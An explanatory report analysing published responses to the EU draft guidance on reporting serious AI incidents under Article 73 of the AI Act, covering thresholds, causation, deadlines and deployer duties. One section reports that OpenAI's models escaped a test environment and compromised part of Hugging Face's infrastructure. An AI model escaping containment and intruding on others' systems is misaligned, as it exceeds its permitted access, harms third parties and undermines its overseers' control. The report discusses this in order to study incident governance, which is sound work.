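# Responses to the EU draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act

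## The reporting duty, the draft guidance and the organisations that answered

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they form part of a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device. Others are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit.

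Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems already on the market to report serious incidents to a national authority. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. On 26 September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on this duty and a reporting template, and accepted comments until 7 November. The disputes in the published answers concern what must be reported, how fast and by whom, and whether a report under another EU law should be enough.

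### Who must report what, and by when

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure, in how it is managed or how it operates, that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
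- (d) serious harm to property or to the environment.

The legislators did not qualify point (c) with a word like "serious", and one of the main disputes about the draft is how narrowly to read it. In this report, a "fundamental-rights incident" means an event under point (c).

The provider sends the report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that can order corrective measures, in the member state where the incident occurred. Under paragraph 37 of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, if the provider does not know the exact location, the deployer's place of business determines which authority receives the report. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a bank or a hospital. Its role is smaller than the provider's. It must alert the provider and the authorities, and it takes over the provider's duties if it cannot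 reach the provider.

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough. Each case also has a final deadline, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

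| Event | Latest date for the report | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days after awareness | Article 73(2) |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness | Article 73(4) |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness | Article 73(3) |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness | Article 73(3) |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states, such as when one operator follows the same unlawful practice in at least three of them at the same time. The Commission counts such an infringement as reportable only if it is also a serious incident (paragraph 32 of the draft).

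A provider that is short of time may send an incomplete report and finish it later. After reporting, it must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder a later inquiry into the causes. The market surveillance authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. It reports fundamental-rights incidents to the national bodies that enforce the relevant law. National authorities must notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, even if they have taken no action on it.

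For medical devices, and for Annex III systems whose providers already report under an equivalent EU law, Article 73 requires providers to report only fundamental-rights incidents.

### An unfinished draft

The legislators gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance that would help providers comply. The draft came almost eight weeks late. The guidance cannot change the law, and only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 73 means. But a compliance department with two days to decide will probably consult the guidance first, as will many authorities, so respondents argued over single adjectives in it.

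The draft has 67 paragraphs. Paragraphs 5 to 36 explain definitions, and the rest cover the duties of each actor and the overlap with other EU reporting laws. Paragraph 2 gives the European Commission's four aims for the reporting duty. The duty should warn authorities early of harmful patterns in high-risk systems, make providers (and, to a certain extent, users) accountable for how the systems work, let authorities take corrective measures in time, and make the operation of these systems more transparent so that the public can trust them.

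Some of these aims conflict. An early-warning system benefits from many reports, including reports of small, similar events, but a large number makes it harder for an authority to act on each notification within seven days. The Commission recognises this second concern in paragraph 25, where it describes the restriction to serious incidents as a way to filter out information that requires no action. The Commission does not estimate in the draft how many reports it expects.

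The draft does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. The Commission excludes that duty from the draft in paragraph 4, and in paragraphs 49 and 50 it refers those providers to a code of practice and promises them a separate template. The template appeared on 4 November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The draft therefore gives no guidance on events like the one in July 2026 that OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, described in Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026).

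The exclusion covers models but not the systems that companies build on them. If a firm sells a recruitment tool that runs on another company's language model, the tool is still a high-risk AI system under Annex III, and the firm must report serious incidents involving it under Article 73.

Parts of the draft guidance are missing. Four lists end in a bracketed ellipsis: environmental harms (paragraph 30), changes to a system that could affect an investigation (paragraph 43), what cooperation with authorities includes (paragraph 45) and when a deployer may treat a provider as unreachable (paragraph 48). Paragraph 41, apparently meant to give an example of a fundamental-rights incident with a medical device, contains only "For example:" and an ellipsis. Paragraph 46 should explain when a provider must communicate with a notified body, which is a private or public body that certifies products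 before sale, but it breaks off after a colon. Paragraph 54, on the Commission's own task of alerting other authorities, is a six-word note. The draft also contains slips, such as paragraph 42's reference to Regulation 2019/1029 instead of 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance regulation.

In paragraphs 64 and 66, the Commission postpones to "a later point" its explanation of how Article 73 fits with data-protection law, cybersecurity law and the sectoral product laws. This delay is more consequential than any of the gaps above. The trade associations cared about this issue more than about almost anything else.

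### The consultation

The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* was an online form, available only in English and open for six weeks. It had 38 questions in five sections. Questions 1 to 26 covered definitions and duties, question 27 covered practical cases, questions 28 to 35 covered other reporting laws that affect Annex III systems, questions 36 and 37 covered those that affect Annex I products, and question 38 covered the template.

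In most of the first section, respondents ticked yes or no to whether the examples in a given paragraph were right. Those who ticked no had 500 characters, roughly 80 words, to explain why. In a follow-up question, respondents could then add further examples, often in up to 1,500 characters, so they had more room to extend the Commission's lists than to explain what was wrong with them. The boxes on overlapping laws allowed 2,000 characters, and respondents had to say there whether the reporting duty in each of five other EU laws is "always", "sometimes" or "never" equivalent to Article 73.

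The form shows how the Commission meant to fill the gaps in the draft. Each of the six incomplete paragraphs has a matching request for material: question 15 for environmental harm, 36 for medical devices, 21 for alterations, 23 for cooperation, 24 for notified bodies and 26 for unreachable providers. (Question 26 mistakenly asks when a deployer cannot reach "the deployer".) These requests are a reasonable way to collect examples from people who know the systems, but a weaker way to find out whether the Commission has set the right thresholds. In questions 10 and 11, for example, the Commission asks for infringements that do and do not interfere with fundamental rights significantly and "on a large scale". It never asks whether large scale is the right test, so a respondent who rejected that test had to fit the objection into the 500 characters under question 9.

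The Commission told respondents that it "may" publish contributions, and it promised a summary based on aggregated data, without direct quotations. By May 2026 neither had appeared on the consultation page, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), which still offered only the draft and the template for download. The Commission may have released a summary elsewhere or later, but none is known. Outsiders therefore do not know how many organisations answered or how they divided on any question.

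### Three public filings

The public can read only the responses that organisations chose to publish themselves. Three are known, from two trade associations and one academic group.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) represents pan-European and global banks, large regional banks, brokers, investors and law firms in wholesale finance. Its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) answers 16 of the 38 questions. It does not comment on harm to health, property or the environment, and concentrates on fundamental rights, causation, the deployer's role and overlap with financial and data-protection law. A member bank that buys a recruitment tool is a deployer under the Act, and one that builds and uses its own credit-scoring model is both a deployer and a provider. Insurers and consumer lenders outside AFME may see the draft differently, as may loan applicants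 whom the models reject.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a global trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says*. In the notice accompanying its 5 November filing, BSA (2025) asked for guidance that aligns with existing EU laws, defines serious incidents proportionately, and sets workable expectations for providers and deployers. Two days later, BSA (2025) said in a press release that it supports early warning but fears a "noisy, costly" system if companies must report every time a model "hiccups". Many of its members would be providers under the Act, or would supply models and tools to providers, so they would bear much of the cost of a broad reporting duty. This gives them a reason to want a narrow one, but their concern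 about noise could still be valid.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) is an academic research group. *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) gives the group's answers in the order of the questionnaire. It is longer than the response the Commission received through the form, because the form had what the group called an "extremely short character limit". The officials who will revise the draft may therefore have seen only a sentence or two of some of its arguments.

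The three filings are a very small and unbalanced sample. Two come from associations whose members would have to file reports or support those who do. None comes from a consumer organisation, a civil-rights group, an insurer, a medical device maker or a public authority. The Commission explicitly invited civil society and public authorities to respond, and some of these bodies may well have done so. Patients, job applicants and borrowers, the people whom the four kinds of harm mostly concern, are described in the filings only by others. Agreement between AFME and BSA is evidence of what two groups of firms want, not of what industry as a whole wants, and AIAL does not represent all of academia or civil society.

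### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The guidance appears to still be a draft. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In September 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the Commission had still not published the final text, and no later announcement is known.

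The law around the guidance changed on 27 July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, entered into force. Most of the AI Act's remaining rules were due to apply six days later. Parliament and the Council postponed the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the core rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards were late and some member states had not set up their authorities in time. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I.

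Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the legislators did not change its wording or its starting date. Published sources therefore give different dates. In September, an annotated web edition of the European Union's *Article 73* still gave the date as 2 August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, tells firms that the reporting duty will apply from the two later dates.

The bank's answer is more useful to a company, and the structure of the Act supports it. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk AI systems. The rules that make a system high-risk are in Article 6, which belongs to the first of the postponed sections. Until Article 6 applies, no system is classed as high-risk, so Article 73 has no practical effect. The legislators also directly postponed Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to report serious incidents.

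Even then, the early-warning system that the Commission describes in paragraph 2 will receive few reports in its first years. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A CV-sorting tool first sold in November 2027 and left essentially unchanged would stay outside the reporting duty, and so would later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

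The Omnibus also adds Article 75(1a), under which certain providers will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. These are mainly companies that build a high-risk system on a general-purpose model from their own corporate group, and providers of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The rule for companies using their own group's models does not cover critical infrastructure, regulated products or some uses in finance, policing and the courts. The deadlines stay the same. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

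The draft of September 2025 includes none of this, and one passage is now wrong. Paragraph 66 lists machinery among the products whose providers must report under Article 73. The Omnibus moves machinery to the part of Annex I to which Article 73 does not apply. It also obliges the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

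## What counts as a serious incident

A provider has to report only if its AI system had an incident or malfunction and this led to one of the four harms in Article 3(49). The first condition excludes very little. The European Commission's examples of incidents and malfunctions in paragraph 12 of the draft are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. None of these is reportable unless harm follows, so a provider would not have to file a report every time a model "hiccups", which is what BSA fears. Which incidents must be reported therefore depends mostly on how the Commission defines the harms, and its definition for fundamental rights is disputed.

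### Fundamental rights and the "large scale" condition

Point (c), on fundamental rights, is the only part of Article 3(49) without the word "serious". The Commission still applies a seriousness requirement, reasoning in paragraph 24 that Article 73 covers only serious incidents and that point (c) must therefore have a narrow meaning. Under paragraph 26, a breach is reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". The draft guidance gives three examples, without figures for scale: a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different "ethical" (presumably ethnic) backgrounds.

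The Commission's problem is that the definition can cover minor breaches. EU law protecting fundamental rights includes the GDPR, the general data-protection law, and the equal-treatment directives. If a fault in a CV-sorting tool sends one applicant's score to another, that probably breaches a duty under the GDPR, so on a literal reading it is a serious incident, just as a death would be. The authority would have seven days to act on each report, and with a few thousand of them it could easily miss an important one.

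BSA wants reporting to focus on "genuinely serious harms", including events that "seriously infringe fundamental rights". AFME objects more to the threshold's vagueness than to its height. It asks for objective criteria for a large-scale impact, and asks the Commission to clarify whether this condition also applies to deployers. It also points out that the draft seems to cover single incidents elsewhere. Paragraph 13 does list one person's wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm. The paragraph introduces its examples as ways of causing the harms in Article 3(49), and a refused loan could hardly come under any of those except point (c). This would weaken any reply from the Commission that paragraph 13 concerns only causation.

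A vague threshold also makes reporting depend on how cautious a company is. If "large scale" is unclear, a cautious company will report anything that might qualify, while a less cautious one will report almost nothing. The condition may therefore fail to prevent the large number of minor reports it was meant to stop.

The Commission's power to impose this condition at all is also doubtful. The reasoning in paragraph 24 is circular because Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" to include a breach under point (c). A court may use the ordinary meaning of a defined term to interpret an unclear definition, but the legislators wrote "serious" into the other three points and left it out of this one. Their definition of a widespread infringement also shows that they knew how to write a condition about scale. Article 73(7) tasks the Commission with issuing guidance to "facilitate compliance" with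 the reporting duty, which includes explaining an unclear word but not adding a condition.

The legislators narrowed the AI Act's definition of "safety component" but left Article 3(49)(c) unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. In recital 7 of the amending regulation, the European Union explains that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. The legislators may never have discussed point (c), so leaving it unchanged is weak evidence of what they wanted. Still, they had access to the draft guidance for months and did not add its condition to the law.

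The requirement of significant interference is easier to defend than the requirement of scale. A court could accept that trivial breaches fall outside a duty concerned with serious incidents. But seriousness does not normally depend on the number of victims. One death is enough under point (a), and harm that prolongs one patient's hospital stay is enough under paragraph 15. In a footnote to that paragraph, the Commission makes scale one of several factors in judging seriousness. It makes scale a requirement only for fundamental rights. Even BSA, in its press release, asks the Commission to limit reporting to serious infringements without mentioning how many people they must affect.

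The definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, supports the Commission's policy better than it supports the Commission's reading of the law. The Commission quotes the definition in a footnote and says in paragraph 3 that it seeks to align with the OECD "wherever possible". The OECD distinguishes an "AI incident" from a "serious AI incident", which requires a serious violation of human rights or a serious breach of the relevant obligations. Three points of Article 3(49) closely match the OECD's definition of a serious incident, but point (c) matches its definition of an ordinary incident.

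This mismatch could be a drafting slip, but it is unlikely that the EU miscopied the OECD's text. According to *AI Act Incident Notification*, the OECD's report appeared a few days after the European Parliament had announced corrections (a corrigendum) to the text of the Act it had already voted on. The OECD may have borrowed from the Act and added the missing word. In any case, the Commission cannot use a later, non-binding definition to supply a word that the legislators did not adopt.

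No civil-rights group is known to have published a filing, but the Commission's first aim, to warn authorities early of harmful patterns, supports a wider duty to report. Software treats similar people alike, so a credit model that rejects one applicant because of a faulty rule will also reject others with the same characteristics. The first confirmed case is therefore an early warning, and a provider that waits for many cases will report the pattern only after many people have been harmed. Each bank or employer may also see only a few cases, even if the total across all users is large.

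Reports of minor incidents would not necessarily overwhelm the authorities. Article 73(11) refers to incidents on which an authority has taken no action, so the legislators expected some reports to end that way. But someone must still read each report and pass it on. Another option is to keep the reporting duty narrow and let companies report smaller events voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discusses voluntary channels and the reporting of near misses alongside mandatory thresholds. The draft contains no voluntary channel, and near misses fall outside Article 3(49), which covers only incidents that lead to harm.

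### Causation and users' errors

Under paragraph 13, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred. The words "concrete form" matter when something else would have caused a similar harm later. If a triage system wrongly sends a seriously ill patient home and the patient dies that night, the error caused the death even if the illness would have been fatal within a year.

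An AI system can also cause a serious incident indirectly. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a physician makes a wrong diagnosis because of it, and the patient is harmed. The system is still an indirect cause of the harm, even though the physician made the diagnosis. In another example, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

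Article 73(2) requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. AFME finds the combination of "likely" and "indirect" causation confusing without quantitative criteria. Both ideas come from the Act, so the Commission cannot remove them, but it could explain them much better. In paragraph 13 of the draft guidance, it uses "reasonably likely" and "more probable" as if they meant the same thing. However, "more probable" suggests a probability above 50%, while a reasonable likelihood could be lower.

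The difference matters when the causal chain has several steps. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the physician would have made the right diagnosis with a correct image analysis, and a 70% chance that the right diagnosis would have prevented the harm. Each step is more likely than not, but the probability that the faulty analysis caused the harm is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The event is reportable if the provider must judge each step separately, but not if it must judge the whole chain and needs more than 50%. Article 73(2) refers to a link between the AI system and the incident, which favours judging the whole chain. However, the standard is "reasonable likelihood", so 49% should probably suffice. AFME's complaint is therefore justified, but stating which probability the provider should estimate would help more than a precise percentage, because few providers could distinguish 45% from 55% within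 days of an accident.

Paragraph 14 also limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A physician who accepts a system's output without checking it makes a very predictable error, so the provider should still report the resulting harm. If a hospital used a CV-sorting tool to rank patients, the tool's provider would not have to report the resulting harm.

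Article 3(49) contains no exception for users' errors, and the Commission's exception is risky because the provider applies it to its own product. Blaming the user is convenient for the provider, which may do so in good faith before it has investigated. EU law on medical devices is stricter here because its definition of an incident includes use errors due to ergonomic features, as the Commission notes in a footnote. The Commission tells providers in paragraph 22 to submit an initial report on irreversible disruption if the facts are still unclear. The same rule would work for suspected user error, since the Act requires an investigation after the report anyway.

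### Property and critical infrastructure

AFME's example of an objective criterion comes from paragraph 27, on property. Harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The amount of damage, cost of repair or loss in value is not decisive, but it should still exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a machine that cost €40,000, that is €2,000. If a malfunction destroys a €2,500 control unit that the machine needs to run, the harm meets both conditions. A €1,500 repair would fall below the threshold even if the machine had stopped, and €10,000 of cosmetic damage would not count if the machine still worked.

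The percentage is of limited use. It has no minimum in euros, so a €200 phone that stops working after €15 of damage would meet both conditions. If an old machine cost far more than it is now worth, damage could wipe out much of its current value without reaching 5% of the price. The Commission also lists other considerations, such as cultural significance, people's livelihoods and whether the property can be restored. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), a law firm's summary for companies, describes the test mainly as loss of use and omits the percentage.

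A percentage would be even harder to apply to discrimination, because a right has no purchase price. The Commission could set the threshold as a number of victims or as a share of the people the system assessed. A fixed number would favour tools with few users, while a share could exclude a fault that affects thousands of people on a very large platform.

AFME accepted the Commission's strict tests for critical infrastructure and asked for no further examples of irreversible disruption. Under paragraph 21, signs of irreversibility include the need to rebuild physical infrastructure; contamination of water, soil or air; the permanent loss of essential records; and the loss of a satellite that would take years to replace. A two-day regional blackout could be serious but reversible, in which case it would be reportable only if it also caused another of the four harms, such as a death. The irreversibility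 requirement comes from the Act itself, unlike the condition of scale for fundamental rights.

### A recruitment tool that becomes biased

AFME gives the example of a company that sells a recruitment tool running on another firm's general-purpose model. After the developer updates the model, the tool begins to exclude candidates from a specific group or rate them lower. AFME raises the case mainly because it overlaps with employment law, but the example also shows how far the possible readings of point (c) differ.

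AFME's case is simpler than some of the Commission's own examples because the tool changes its behaviour unexpectedly, so it clearly malfunctions. In paragraph 62, a credit model uses applicants' postcodes and rejects people from minority neighbourhoods. That model may work exactly as its provider intended. The Commission describes an incident in paragraph 8 as an unplanned deviation in performance, which, taken literally, would exclude discrimination that results from a system's design.

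Which group the update disadvantages also matters. EU employment law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. If the update disadvantages graduates of small universities, it may be unfair without breaching an obligation under point (c). Suppose instead that it disadvantages women, and that 200 employers use the tool.

| What has happened | Literal reading of point (c) | Significant interference only | Significant interference on a large scale |
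|---|---|---|---|
| The update is installed, but the tool has assessed nobody | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| The tool rejects one woman because of her sex | Reportable | Probably reportable | Probably not reportable |
| It rejects 20 women at one employer | Reportable | Reportable | Unclear |
| It rejects four women at each of the 200 employers | Reportable | Reportable | Probably reportable |

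The last column shows the draft's position. A numerical threshold would remove its uncertainty but could also exclude the worst case. With a minimum of 1,000 victims, the 800 women in the last row would not trigger a report, and no employer would have seen more than four of them. The Commission could reduce this problem by counting everyone the faulty tool assessed instead of only confirmed victims. The provider usually knows that number sooner, and it better reflects how far the fault may have spread.

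If the rejections occur in at least three member states, they may also be a widespread infringement, which has a two-day reporting deadline. That deadline applies only to serious incidents, so the "large scale" condition also limits when it applies, although the legislators had already set a separate geographical test for it.

The provider should be able to prove causation by running the same CVs through the tool with the old and new models and comparing the results, if the model's developer still offers the old version. The harm "in its concrete form" is a rejected woman's exclusion because of her sex, so it should not matter that she might have failed at the interview anyway.

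### OpenAI's report to the AI Office

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the event to the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argue that the event was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The relevant duty is in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models, rather than Article 73. But the Commission notes in paragraph 50 that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems.

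Article 3(49) does not mention cyberattacks. If a high-risk system broke into another company's servers, its provider would have to report the break-in only if it led to one of the four harms. Disruption of critical infrastructure would count only if it was irreversible, and property damage only if it was serious. A leak of personal data could qualify under point (c), but under the draft only if it was large-scale. A break-in that the victim contained quickly might not be reportable. Thresholds elsewhere leave similar gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

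## How fast to report, who reports, and what may be changed meanwhile

A provider must report a serious incident within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act and the draft guidance differ on when this period begins.

### When the clock starts

Under Article 73(2), the reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission mentions only the provider's awareness in paragraph 38 of the draft, but writes "provider/deployer" in paragraph 22, on critical infrastructure.

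Suppose an ambulance service learns on 1 March that its dispatch software ranked an emergency call too low and that the caller suffered lasting injuries. The service tells the software's provider on 12 March. The provider must report by 16 March if the deadline runs from the day the ambulance service found out, but has until 27 March if it runs from the day the provider found out.

The words "where applicable" support the later date. They also appear in Article 73(5), which allows the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" to submit an incomplete report. There they must refer to a deployer that is reporting in the provider's place. If they mean the same in Article 73(2), the deployer's awareness matters only once the deployer has taken over the duty to report. This reading also protects providers from deadlines that expire before they hear of the incident. The earlier date would put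 more pressure on companies to pass on bad news quickly, but deployers must already alert the authority immediately themselves.

It is also unclear what a provider must be aware of for the 15-day period to start. If the period started only once the provider had established a likely causal link, the limit would add almost nothing, because the provider must report immediately at that point. The period should therefore start when the provider knows of the harm and has some reason to connect it with its system. The draft template, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has one field for the date of detection and another for the "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability". A provider could count its deadline from the second date and gain time by postponing its legal assessment.

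Fifteen days is the maximum. Article 73(2) also requires the reporting period to take account of the incident's severity, a requirement the Commission does not mention in paragraph 38.

### Incomplete first reports

Few providers could find out within two days why a complex system failed, so under Article 73(5) they "may" send an incomplete report first. In paragraph 39 of the draft guidance, the Commission changes "may" to "should" where an incomplete report is necessary to meet the deadline. This makes little practical difference, since a provider that cannot finish in time has no other way to comply.

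In the first report, the Commission asks what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and it leaves definitive root causes to the final report, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes in a comparison of reporting frameworks. The paper cautions that open-ended questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

Neither the Act nor the draft sets a date for the complete report, whereas the EU's network security law, NIS2, allows a month. A provider could send a few lines on the second day and take half a year to send the rest. The authority has a seven-day deadline, and the Act makes no exception for incomplete notifications, so the authority may have to decide whether to restrict a system when the provider has only guessed at the cause.

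### One day for deployers

Article 26(5) requires a deployer that has identified a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the interruption of AI agents, also reads the article as requiring the deployer to inform the provider before the authority. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours in paragraph 47 of the draft guidance. It does not say whether each notification has its own 24-hour limit, but the sentence covers all the recipients, so the deployer should probably contact them all within 24 hours.

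In its *Consultation Response* (2025), AFME first objects that it is unclear why deployers get one day and providers get 15. One reason is that the deployer passes on what it has seen, while the provider must assess causation and file a report. The provider also often depends on the deployer to learn of the harm at all. If each had 15 days, a month could pass before the authority heard from either. Article 26(5) sets no maximum period for deployers, so the Commission has not shortened a longer period set by law.

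AFME's objection is stronger for reports to the authority than for notices to the supplier. An employee can phone a supplier within minutes, but a bank will probably want its lawyers to check any message to a regulator. The bank must also decide whether the event is a serious incident, which is hard under the "large scale" condition when it sees only its own cases.

The Commission could keep the 24-hour deadline but require much less in the notice to the authority: the system, the harm and the time, without any view on the cause. It could also explain when a deployer has "identified" a serious incident, since the deployer's duty to report under Article 26(5) begins then. A first complaint from a rejected applicant is presumably too early to count.

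AFME also suggests that a report by the provider should make the deployer's report unnecessary. The Commission cannot grant this in guidance, because Article 26(5) contains no such exception. A separate notice is also useful because a provider that blames the user for an accident may decide not to report it, and then the authority will hear of it only from the deployer.

Still, AFME is right about the duplication. If 200 employers discover the same fault in a recruitment tool, they must send 200 notices on top of the provider's own report. This is the kind of noise that BSA fears, although the authority would also learn from the notices how far the fault had spread. Once the provider has reported, the authority could give deployers a reference number to quote, so that each would need to add only its own figures. BSA does not propose a number of hours for deployers in its notice about its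 filing.

### When the provider does not answer

If a deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer, with the necessary adjustments. Under paragraph 48 of the draft, a provider that "does not answer within 24 hours" counts as unreachable. The Commission gives no other case, so AFME's request for further guidance on when a deployer must take over is justified.

Some cases are easy to add, such as a provider that has gone out of business or whose contact details no longer work, but others need a decision. An automatic reply hardly counts as an answer, but a provider that confirms receipt and then does nothing has been reached, so the duty to report should stay with it. Someone must also decide which company completes the report if a silent provider replies on the third day.

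How a provider's duties are adjusted when they pass to a deployer matters as much as what triggers the transfer. A bank that has bought a recruitment tool can stop using it, save its records and compare past decisions. It usually cannot inspect or retrain the model, so it could not carry out the investigation and corrective action that Article 73(6) requires of a provider. The Commission should limit the transferred duties to what a deployer can do with the access it has.

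Under the Omnibus, some providers report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, so a deployer that takes over reporting from one of them also needs to know whether to report to the AI Office.

### A failure at a heating plant

The two 24-hour periods can together use up the whole two-day deadline for critical infrastructure. Suppose that an AI safety component in a district-heating plant fails on a winter morning and destroys a boiler for which no replacement is readily available. The plant's operator is the deployer. (Most AI systems that manage infrastructure fall under Annex III, and in paragraphs 57 and 60 the Commission limits their reports to fundamental-rights incidents. Boilers are pressure equipment, which falls under Annex I.)

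| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The operator notices the failure. |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The operator tells the provider at the last permitted moment. Its notice to the authority is probably due by now as well. |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | The provider has not answered, so its duties pass to the operator. |
| Wednesday, midnight | The two-day limit ends if it runs from the operator's awareness. |
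| Thursday, midnight | The limit ends if it runs from the provider's receipt of the message. |
| Friday, midnight | The limit ends if it starts afresh when the duties pass to the operator. |

If two days meant exactly 48 hours from when the operator became aware, the limit would expire at the moment the operator acquired the duty. Under Regulation 1182/71, the EU's general law on time limits, the day of the triggering event does not count, so the operator has 15 hours, until midnight.

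Restarting the clock on Wednesday would be easier on the operator, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act, which counts from awareness, and it would reward operators for waiting. The problem with the Thursday deadline is that two companies may have to file the same report, because someone at the provider may have read the message on Tuesday without replying, which would make the provider aware of the incident too.

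The Commission could solve most of this by treating the operator's Tuesday notice to the authority as an incomplete first report, which Article 73(5) already lets a deployer submit "where applicable". The operator would then meet the deadline on any of these readings and write one document instead of two. Even under the present draft, an operator that acts faster has less of a problem. If it calls the provider at 10:00 on Monday, it takes over reporting at 10:00 on Tuesday and has until midnight on Wednesday.

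Weekends make the mismatch worse. Under Regulation 1182/71, a period of two days or more must include at least two working days, but a period set in hours runs through Saturday and Sunday. If the boiler fails on a Friday morning, the operator may have to treat a provider with no weekend staff as unreachable by Sunday morning, even though the two-day limit would not end until midnight on Tuesday. The Commission could avoid this by counting the provider's silence in working hours, at least where the Act's deadline leaves enough time.

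### Answering the authority within a day

The draft's third 24-hour rule applies to providers. Article 73(6) requires them to cooperate with the authorities during an investigation. The Commission says in paragraph 45 that this includes communicating and reacting "within reasonable time, but not later than 24 hours". The law firm Freshfields summarises the rule as a duty to respond within 24 hours.

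AFME prefers to describe cooperation as open communication and timely sharing of information. It supports the words "within a reasonable time" and wants nothing further specified. That would leave authorities without a standard when a provider stalls, but the Commission's fixed limit does not suit every request. A provider can confirm within a day that it has received a question. It may need a week to rerun thousands of past decisions or to get records from the developer of the underlying model. The word "reacting" could cover an acknowledgement, and the Commission should confirm that it does. The authority should then set a separate date for the full answer.

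### Repairs and evidence

Under Article 73(6), a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that "may affect" a later evaluation of the causes. The rule is needed because providers will usually want to repair the system at once, and the repair may destroy evidence of what went wrong.

In paragraph 42, the Commission applies the rule to "any change" that could negatively affect the authority's work, whereas the Act mentions only investigations that involve altering the system. A repair is not necessarily an investigation, so this broader reading stretches the text, but it fits the rule's purpose because an update can erase evidence whatever the provider's motive.

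Paragraph 43 lists factors for deciding whether a change counts:

- whether it alters components directly involved in the incident, for example through software updates, hardware replacements or configuration changes;
- whether it makes data unavailable, for example by overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools;
- whether it makes the sequence of events harder to reconstruct, for example by modifying log files or sensor data.

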